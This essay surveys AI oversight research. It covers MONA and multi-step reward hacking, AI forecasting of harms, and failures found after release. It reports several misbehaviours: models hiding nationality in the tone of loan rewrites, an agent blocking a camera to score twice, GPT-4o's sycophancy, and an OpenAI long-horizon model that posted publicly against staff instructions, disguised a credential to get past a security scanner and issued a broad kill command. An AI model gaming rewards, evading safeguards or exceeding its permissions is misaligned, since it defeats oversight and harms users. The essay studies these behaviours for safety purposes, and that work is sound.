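In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue against showing outcomes to the people or systems that give rewards, at least when training AI much more capable than today's. They are concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI follows a plan of several steps to exploit a flaw in the reward. Each step may look harmless, and the people supervising the training may never understand the plan.

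Suppose a company rewards its AI tutor for the average mark in the June exam. The tutor could learn to discourage weaker pupils from taking the exam. Expressing doubts about their ability in October and suggesting easier courses in March would raise the average even if no pupil learned anything. Training on real or simulated June results would reward this strategy even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

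MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so early steps that prepare a later trick earn part of its reward. MONA chooses each action to maximize

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer considers useful at the time.

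MONA therefore relies on foresight feedback. In the tutor example, a teacher would judge in October whether a reply was likely to help the pupil learn. A remark that discouraged the pupil from taking the exam would earn no credit for raising the average in June, so the tutor would have no reason to make it unless the teacher approved of it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that were so easy that poor programs passed. MONA used the same rewards but did not count the program's reward when training the model to write tests. The model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

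In another task, a Gemini model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that using nationality would improve the score, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favorably, and described the same finances more doubtfully when the researchers changed the nationality to English. Changing nationalities sharply reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

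The remaining task was a simple grid game in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. Even with large errors, they could find a planning length at which the agent did well without blocking the camera, but that length had to be longer than MONA's single step.

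### The dispute over hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues say hindsight simulation has the weakness they want to avoid, and a variant of the loan task illustrates it. They gave the rewritten application to a separate, fixed model and calculated the approval from that model's loan decision, instead of asking an overseer to approve the application. Even though the second model was fixed, the agent again learned to manipulate the process by hiding nationality in its tone, because this led that model to make decisions that scored well.

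This weakness depends on a flaw in how the developers score outcomes. The loan data rewarded using nationality, which the designers did not want. In the television study, the score measured what the shopper wanted, so influencing the shopper toward a higher score was good advice. Scoring the tutor on simulated average marks would encourage manipulation, and a simulated measure of what every pupil understood would allow less of it. Developers rarely have a perfect measure, though, and a more capable AI will find more ways to exploit an imperfect one.

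Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot prevent reward hacking in a single step, such as an answer that flatters the user. A tutor that writes out complete solutions because teachers like them needs no multi-step plan to do so, and MONA would train it to continue. Hindsight simulation could expose the problem if the simulator predicted the harm. The two methods therefore address different failures, and the better choice depends on whether the overseer's judgment or the outcome measure is easier to exploit.

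Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to give approval, from safest to least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market, makes the forecast | The forecast may favor a trick without revealing it |
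| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may exploit anything the simulator reproduces |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The incentives are those of ordinary reinforcement learning |

An assisted evaluator could fit the second or third row. A predicted result alone could hide a trick, as the SmartVault's camera footage could. So the helper has to explain how the result would come about, and the evaluator has to be able to judge the explanation.

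*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a simple way to ask for such judgments. Raters ranked pieces of advice once by what the person would most want to hear now, and once by what would help the person make progress, even if it was less comforting. Separating the questions keeps raters from treating comfort as a sign of long-term benefit. As the paper notes, both rankings are still predictions, so they need to be checked against what happens to people afterwards.

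MONA's other drawback is that it discourages good strategies that overseers do not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played in a 2016 match. Top players took the move for a mistake and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. An AI tutor might also discover an effective way to teach fractions that looks odd to every teacher. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. They expect MONA to become more useful as AI systems grow harder to supervise.

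### Learning to approve

In the grid game, the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, an advantage that real overseers lack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this overseer with one that learned from examples. The new overseer estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behavior and subtracted the probability that it belonged to cheating.

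In the original results, which Heath rechecked from the published data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5 percent of games. Agents trained using MONA with ideal approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. The best agent trained with learned approval also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent.

An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is not good evidence that learned approval is safe. Training also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back. Heath's result does show that MONA's success with ideal approval may not carry over when a model has to learn what to approve.

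An overseer could also use outcomes to improve its foresight without letting them directly decide which actions to reward. It would record a prediction before each outcome and later learn from its mistakes. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) applies a related idea to an agent's judgment of its own actions. The agent answers several times whether an action will succeed, using only the information available when it acts, and the majority answer counts as its prediction. Training then weights attempts differently when their outcomes contradict the prediction. Because the agent is still trained on the outcomes, the method lacks MONA's protection against multi-step tricks.

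This kind of learning needs many real outcomes. A coding agent can get them within minutes by running its programs, but the overseer of an AI tutor would get exam results only once a school year.

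## How far ahead AI systems can predict

An AI helper that warns in September that a tutor will lower exam marks in June is forecasting nine months ahead. As of late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody knows how well these systems forecast a year or more ahead, because a system has to be at least a year old before anyone can check its one-year forecasts.

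### Scoring forecasts

If a forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Researchers therefore judge forecasters on many events at once. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time, and so on for every other probability. The Brier score also depends on how well the forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

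Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. As an example, two helpers assess the same ten tutors, three of which later lower pupils' marks:

| | Forecast that the tutor will lower marks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Helper A | 30 percent for all ten tutors | 0.21 |
| Helper B | 60 percent for five tutors, including the three harmful ones, and 0 percent for the rest | 0.12 |

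Both helpers are perfectly calibrated, but only helper B gives a school any reason to choose one tutor over another.

When harms are rare, a helper can get a low Brier score without distinguishing harmful tutors from harmless ones. If 5 tutors in 100 are harmful, a helper that gives every tutor a 5 percent chance of being harmful scores 0.0475. A helper's score is therefore informative only when compared with the score from always predicting the average rate.

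### Questions that resolve within months

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, the test has two types of question. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms, and "dataset" questions are generated automatically from records such as economic statistics and share prices.

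In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still ranked ahead of the best AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gave their Brier score as 0.081, roughly the score from always giving the correct answer a 72 percent chance. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best AI 0.017 points behind, a gap of about a year of progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

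AI systems have probably already matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A system joins the main ranking 50 days after its first forecasts, so a newly ranked system's score reflects only questions that resolved within about seven weeks.

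The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism, though the company sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the result.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament. That difference was well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in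 the summer 2026 tournament. The forecasts can't have looked much more than half a year ahead, because the tournament is seasonal and Metaculus had published the results by December 1.

A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the ten best, finishing 12.08 points behind the professionals. A company that wants AI forecasts therefore needs to know which systems to trust. It can learn this from a season of results, but it has no comparable record for forecasts over several years.

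On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the Cup has a four-month horizon, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Entrants earn the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest, so part of their success comes from updating their forecasts as news arrives. Someone who rates a tutor's reply in September lacks this advantage, because they cannot revise the rating in February.

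AI forecasts cost much less than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Buying a forecast for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts that OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT reward model would cost about $100,000 at $3 per forecast, compared with $330 million at $10,000 per forecast.

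### Predicting the effect of a decision

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about whether something will happen, but a rater needs to know what effect an AI tutor would have. If schools buy the tutor because their marks are already falling, a forecast of low marks in those schools could be correct even though the tutor is harmless.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes conditional forecasting as an open problem. Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another occurs. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions, and its staff believed AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters. To study causal forecasts, the staff are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change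 one thing and see what follows.

Randomized trials measure causal effects directly, so predicting their results is a closer test of the skill a rater needs. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked how large the effects would be. The results became public only after each model's stated knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

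Vivalt measured the errors in standard deviations to compare different outcomes on one scale. Astra's median error was 0.053 and its average error was 0.098. Predicting the average result of the other papers would have given errors of 0.082 and 0.122. On an exam where marks have a standard deviation of 15, Astra's errors would be 0.8 and 1.5 marks. If Astra were that accurate about tutors, it could usually distinguish a tutor that lowers exam results by 3 marks from one with no effect.

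The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. The width of a range would therefore help a rater decide how much weight to give a forecast.

This is the best evidence that AI could predict what a tutor would do to pupils, but few of the trials found negative effects, and the models rarely predicted them, so the results don't show much about whether AI can foresee harm. The main figures also combine short and long follow-ups. The models had detailed study plans to work from, and their forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. But a company about to release a tutor may not know which pupils will use it or for how long.

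Predicting an unpublished result is also easier in one respect than predicting the future, because the conditions that shaped the result may already be on record. A trial that reported in May 2026 may have ended in 2024. Text written up to April 2026 would not include the result, but a model's training data could describe schools, prices and technology during the trial. To forecast an outcome next June, the model would have to predict those conditions as well.

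Earlier studies looked mostly at quick reactions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, which was at least as good as human forecasters achieved. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4's forecasts for a study of emotions and gender (*Can large language models help predict results*). The forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

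A model whose predictions correlate highly with real effects puts those effects in roughly the right order, but it may still get their sizes wrong. If three tutors raise marks by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is three times too large. Simulated answers can also look like real ones without changing as real answers would in response to a treatment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Simulated pupils fail in this way if they improve as much after irrelevant feedback as after relevant feedback.

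Field experiments observe behavior in ordinary life, which is closer to how pupils use a tutor. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported that models predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78 percent accuracy, but that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were much harder to predict. The tutor's effect could well depend on social norms, for instance if pupils come to regard handing in its solutions as normal. The 276 experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

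### When the model already knows the outcome

The quickest way to test long-range forecasts would be to ask a model about past events. Researchers could describe an AI tutor released in 2022 and ask a current model what happened to its pupils by 2025. But if the model's training text included the answer, the test would measure memory instead of forecasting ability, a problem researchers call leakage.

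Leakage can make a model with no forecasting skill look good. If a model has memorized the outcomes of 40 out of 100 past cases and answers 50 percent for the rest, its Brier score is 0.15, much better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50 percent every time, even though it has not predicted anything. Telling the model to ignore the memorized outcomes does not solve the problem, because they still affect its answers. Web searches can also leak outcomes, since a page first published before an event may have been updated afterwards.

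To guard against models recalling results instead of predicting them, Vivalt searched for earlier mentions of the results in talks, abstracts and news reports, and excluded papers whose findings had already appeared. She also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They recalled none from the papers she kept but some from the papers she had excluded. Even when she removed up to half of the remaining papers, starting with those each model had predicted best, the models still did better than a forecast based on the average result of the papers that were left.

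Past cases are a fairer test of a model's forecasts if its training data ends before the outcome. Testing a ten-year forecast this way would require a model that had read nothing from the past ten years. Astral Codex Ten describes removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI as the "dream" way to test long-range forecasts. Developers could come close by training a model only on older text, but that model would know little about current AI systems, and its accuracy might differ from that of a model also trained on recent text.

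### A year and beyond

There is no scored record of today's AI systems forecasting a year or more ahead, either on tournament questions or on harms from AI products. The Hindustan Times article reports that a forecaster at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting AI, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead. It adds that competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

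Research suggests that people's forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, but that accuracy falls more slowly for skilled forecasters. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters judged which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. AI systems that match superforecasters over seven weeks might also match them over 300 days, but nobody has shown this.

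AI systems readily give long-range probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, it gave a 7 percent chance and a sensible explanation that included the many viruses involved and the project's limited funding. People can check those reasons now, but they can't score the forecast until 2040. Even then, scoring it may be difficult because, according to the system, the country does not routinely count colds.

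Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, examined past long-range forecasts made by people and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, few included probabilities, and most could not be compared with a simple baseline. Warnings about AI systems will have the same problems unless the people who record them specify the harm, how they will measure it, and the date.

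### Tools that list possible harms

Some tools have the more modest aim of helping developers think of harms before release. AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023, starts from a description of a planned AI system. It combines the people who might be affected with ways the system could go wrong, such as giving a false answer, and turns each combination into a short unfinished story. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the stories with possible harms.

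AHA! listed 4,113 possible harms from five planned systems. Crowd workers and the model together produced a more varied list than either did alone. In interviews, nine professionals who work on responsible AI said that the tool had suggested harms and affected groups they would not have considered, but that using it could mean reviewing a long list of harms instead of thinking them up.

Farsight, a tool Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, shows developers news about similar AI incidents while they write instructions for an AI application. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developers can edit. In a study of 42 people, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight, and they rated it more useful than existing resources. They also said it encouraged them to think beyond immediate harms.

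Allaham and Diakopoulos collected descriptions of AI's negative effects from thousands of news articles, sorted them into ten categories, and tested whether language models could generate descriptions of similar quality and range. A small model trained on the news examples did about as well as the much larger GPT-4, which left gaps in some categories. News is a useful source because it includes harms that developers did not expect, but it overrepresents harms that have already attracted attention.

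These studies measured the number, variety and quality of the harms on the lists, or how useful people found them. None of them followed the systems after release to see which harms occurred. They therefore show that AI can broaden a developer's thinking, but not that it can predict harm.

Researchers have done little to follow up on lists of risks written by people, either. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) describes 21 risks and marks each as "observed" or "anticipated", so researchers could easily check which of the anticipated risks have since occurred. The results would be hard to score, because the risks have no probabilities or dates, and some are so broad that an example was almost certain to turn up.

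Weidinger and colleagues expected to miss risks that only become visible with time. The risk on their list most similar to the overhelpful tutor's harm is overreliance, which they connect with systems that seem human and so lead people to overestimate the systems' abilities. But pupils can judge the tutor's abilities correctly and still learn less because it does the work for them. A developer who checked only for the listed cause could therefore miss the tutor's harm, even though the list included a similar risk.

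### From a named harm to a probability

AI's main advantage in finding harms is how much it can read. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. An AI assistant with this ability could find a Korean study of homework apps or a teachers' union complaint that no rater would have come across. The forecaster also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

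Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened and adjust for the details of the case, but an unfamiliar AI system may have few precedents. Astral Codex Ten reports that this method has repeatedly failed for AI itself, because both people and AI systems underestimated how quickly AI would advance. Some experts see these failures as a single large error that affected many related questions, so it may not recur. If the method does work badly for AI, forecasts about the effects of new AI systems could be unreliable too. An AI system helping with evaluation would also have to predict how the new system would behave after release.

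An AI system's broad knowledge is likely to help its predictions most when a new product causes harm in a familiar way. For example, parents did their children's homework long before AI tutors existed, so a model trained on writing about teaching should be able to explain why pupils learn less when someone else does their homework. It would have less evidence to draw on when predicting the effects of millions of pupils using the same tutor and schools changing their exams in response.

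A thorough helper would name some harm for every tutor, so to choose between tutors, a rater needs to know how much more likely each harm is with one than with another. The low, medium and high labels in the simulations by Sun and colleagues are enough to sort a list but too vague to score. If one person takes "medium" to mean 20 percent and another takes it to mean 60 percent, they can agree on the label and still choose different tutors.

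AI can also help people estimate probabilities. In a 991-person experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, participants who could consult a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made forecasts that were 24 to 28 percent more accurate. The result is encouraging for assisted evaluators, but the questions were short-range, so it does not show that they can predict a harm a year away.

Checking such probabilities for rare harms would take many cases. If a helper gives each tutor a 5 percent chance of lowering marks and the true rate is 10 percent, researchers would need to follow about 185 tutors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error. They could build a record of the helper's accuracy faster by asking it about earlier signs of harm. In September, a helper could forecast how many pupils in November will still attempt problems before asking for the solution, and how pupils will do on a January test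 without the tutor. By February, the school would know whether those forecasts had been accurate and how seriously to take the warning about June.

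## What testing missed and release revealed

AI companies learn how good their tests are soon after a release, because millions of people start using the model at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of problems that their tests missed. These accounts make it possible to distinguish the problems that a rater with an AI helper could have found before release from those that appeared only in data from many users.

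### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, OpenAI ran the update on standard problem sets in subjects such as math and coding, and on tests of its conversation and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It also gave the update to a small number of ChatGPT users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies, and how much they used it. These results generally looked good. Some expert testers who talked with the model before launch felt its behavior was slightly off, but they were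 more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

The release began on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasted less than a week could affect many people.

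The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the main reward and 3 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the flattering reply scores 1 point lower overall (0.8 × −2 + 0.2 × 3). If they make up 50 percent, it scores half a point higher.

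The user trial could not reveal this problem, because it also measured whether people liked the replies. When training and testing rely on the same kind of approval, a model that has learned to win approval will do well in both.

A rater with an AI helper could probably have caught the sycophancy before release by comparing the model's replies with OpenAI's written rules for its models, which already discouraged it. The rater would not have had to forecast anything, because the sycophancy was present in the replies. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time but had no launch test for it. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy and will block a launch over a model's behavior even when user trials look good.

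The effects on users are harder to establish. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's explanations, cites *Rolling Stone*'s reporting on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. According to the commentary, this was already happening before the update, which made it much worse, and nobody had said how often it happened. At the end of July, an article by Kashmir Hill about people who "spiraled" after talking to a chatbot prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the case. OpenAI noticed within three days that the model was flattering people, but stories about the effects of such conversations were still coming out three months later.

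### Failures that took a long run to appear

Some failures appear only when an AI agent works for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company first gave it to a limited group of its own staff. When the model met a technical restriction, it often kept trying to get around it, whereas earlier models had usually stopped.

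In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the challenge's instructions ask entrants to submit their work publicly. After an hour, the model found a weakness in the restrictions on outside access and posted its work on the public site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it.

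In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential and wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

A reviewer with the full record could have caught both failures, and the second would have been easy to catch because the model's output described what it was doing. OpenAI's tests missed them because they did not reproduce such long runs, and its safeguards checked only one action at a time. An AI helper that picks out the suspicious steps in a record of several hours would be useful, but someone still has to let the model run long enough to produce the record.

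OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. It then repeated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

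OpenAI gives no figures for this check, which used situations like those that had inspired the safeguards, so it provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. The severity ratings may also depend partly on luck. In one "low-severity" miss, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. The limited release clearly helped, since few people were using the model and OpenAI could withdraw it at once. A school could likewise limit the risk by trying a tutor in one class first, but it would still have to wait until June for the exam results.

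### Conversations that people rated highly and later regretted

Anthropic's researchers have looked for slower effects on users in a much larger set of records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, the assistant might repeatedly confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on him, or a user might send a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

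Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The researchers caution that their rates are not precise.

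A transcript rarely reveals a person's values or later actions, so the main ratings measure the potential for harm. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

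Some conversations also contained evidence of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, people had adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by confronting supposed conspirators or ending relationships. In 0.018 percent, people had done something they seemed to recognize as wrong for them, such as sending an AI-written message they then regretted. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers could count only harm that people revealed in the same conversation.

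Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when a conversation showed that the user had acted against their values, which was often clear from the regret they expressed, but it was above average when the user had adopted a false belief.

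Hindsight improves feedback only if the rater can recognize a bad outcome. People who regretted a message had seen its effects, and their ratings reflected that. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy had also lived with the result, but most still believed it, so their ratings did not reveal the harm. This evidence is indirect because each rating covered a whole conversation and the users never saw an alternative reply.

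The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, which had been trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies, would discourage disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such replies, had Claude write up to 32 replies to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. If the reward model penalized disempowering replies, they should have been selected less often as the number of replies to choose from grew. Their share stayed about the same, which suggests that the reward model neither discouraged nor strongly favored them. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

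A critic would easily find many of the worst replies. An assistant that writes "CONFIRMED" to someone who describes a surveillance plot has made a visible mistake, and the study used an AI model to detect such mistakes. But moderate or severe cases also became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, and a critic reading one conversation could not have found that trend. Even with this data, Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether the models had changed, users had become more open about their problems, or different people had started giving ratings.

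### Published incidents and existing safeguards

Many companies use moderation systems to check a chatbot's messages and block harmful ones. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these systems would have prevented real incidents. They reviewed more than 700 reports and collected 68 harmful conversations whose text was wholly or largely public. They then rewrote the chatbot's part of each conversation to remove the fault, and ran ten moderation systems on both versions to count false alarms as well as missed problems.

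They found a significant gap in protection, which the causes of the incidents may partly explain. Only 15 percent involved deliberate abuse by users, while 76 percent came from flaws in the model. The most common problem, in more than a third of incidents, was false or invented information. A filter designed to detect hateful or violent language is unlikely to flag a polite message that contains a factual error.

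A helper that checks facts would suit these cases better. In one of the costliest, a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot contained a factual error, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Someone with a search engine could have found the error before the video appeared.

Le Jeune and colleagues counted harm to the company that ran the chatbot, mostly damage to its reputation, so their collection includes harm to users only when it also harmed the company. They also required the text of a conversation that showed the failure, which excludes slow harms like the overhelpful tutor's.

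### Why small tests miss rare failures

A model can also pass an honest and well-designed test because a failure is rare. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance that n independent tests reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that happens once in a million conversations has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. If people have ten million conversations a day with the model after release, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

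| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests show it | Expected cases per day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

If 10,000 tests reveal no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a system used 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily.

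Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If an AI grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, ten million conversations would yield about 10,000 false alarms along with the ten real cases.

Tests miss some failures for reasons other than rarity. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, 10,000 ordinary conversations would contain about eight with a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. GPT-4o's flattery was evidently common enough for OpenAI to notice within days. Testers needed realistic conversations and a reason to look for these problems more than they needed additional tests.

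### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Developers can learn more from a small test if they measure how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 will usually look safe if a tester asks once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each request produces the bad behavior, even when that probability is very small. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of requests.

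Let p_n be the highest probability to expect among n requests. Jones and colleagues found that for large n, it approximately follows the rule

−log(−log p_n) = c + d · log n

where c and d are numbers estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the small test. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p_n by the same factor. As an illustration, suppose the highest probability is 0.01 percent among 100 requests and 0.1 percent among 1,000. The factor is then three-quarters, and the rule predicts the last two rows:

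| Number of requests | −log p_n (natural logarithm) | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across their experiments on this task, the method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

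A company can use a forecast that is accurate only to within a factor of ten to tell whether to expect a failure every day or every few years. The method assumes that later requests will resemble those in the test, but Jones and colleagues point out that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt to it. They tested predictions for at most a thousand times as many requests as the original test, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives.

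The method also works only for failures that someone can recognize in the output. A company could use it to predict how often an AI tutor will give a pupil dangerous instructions for a chemistry experiment, but not how much less pupils will learn if the tutor gives them complete solutions.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI uses real conversations to look for problems that its prepared tests might miss. In one approach, AI models search past conversations for places where a user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. This can reveal unexpected problems, but only after a model has been released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to look for them earlier.

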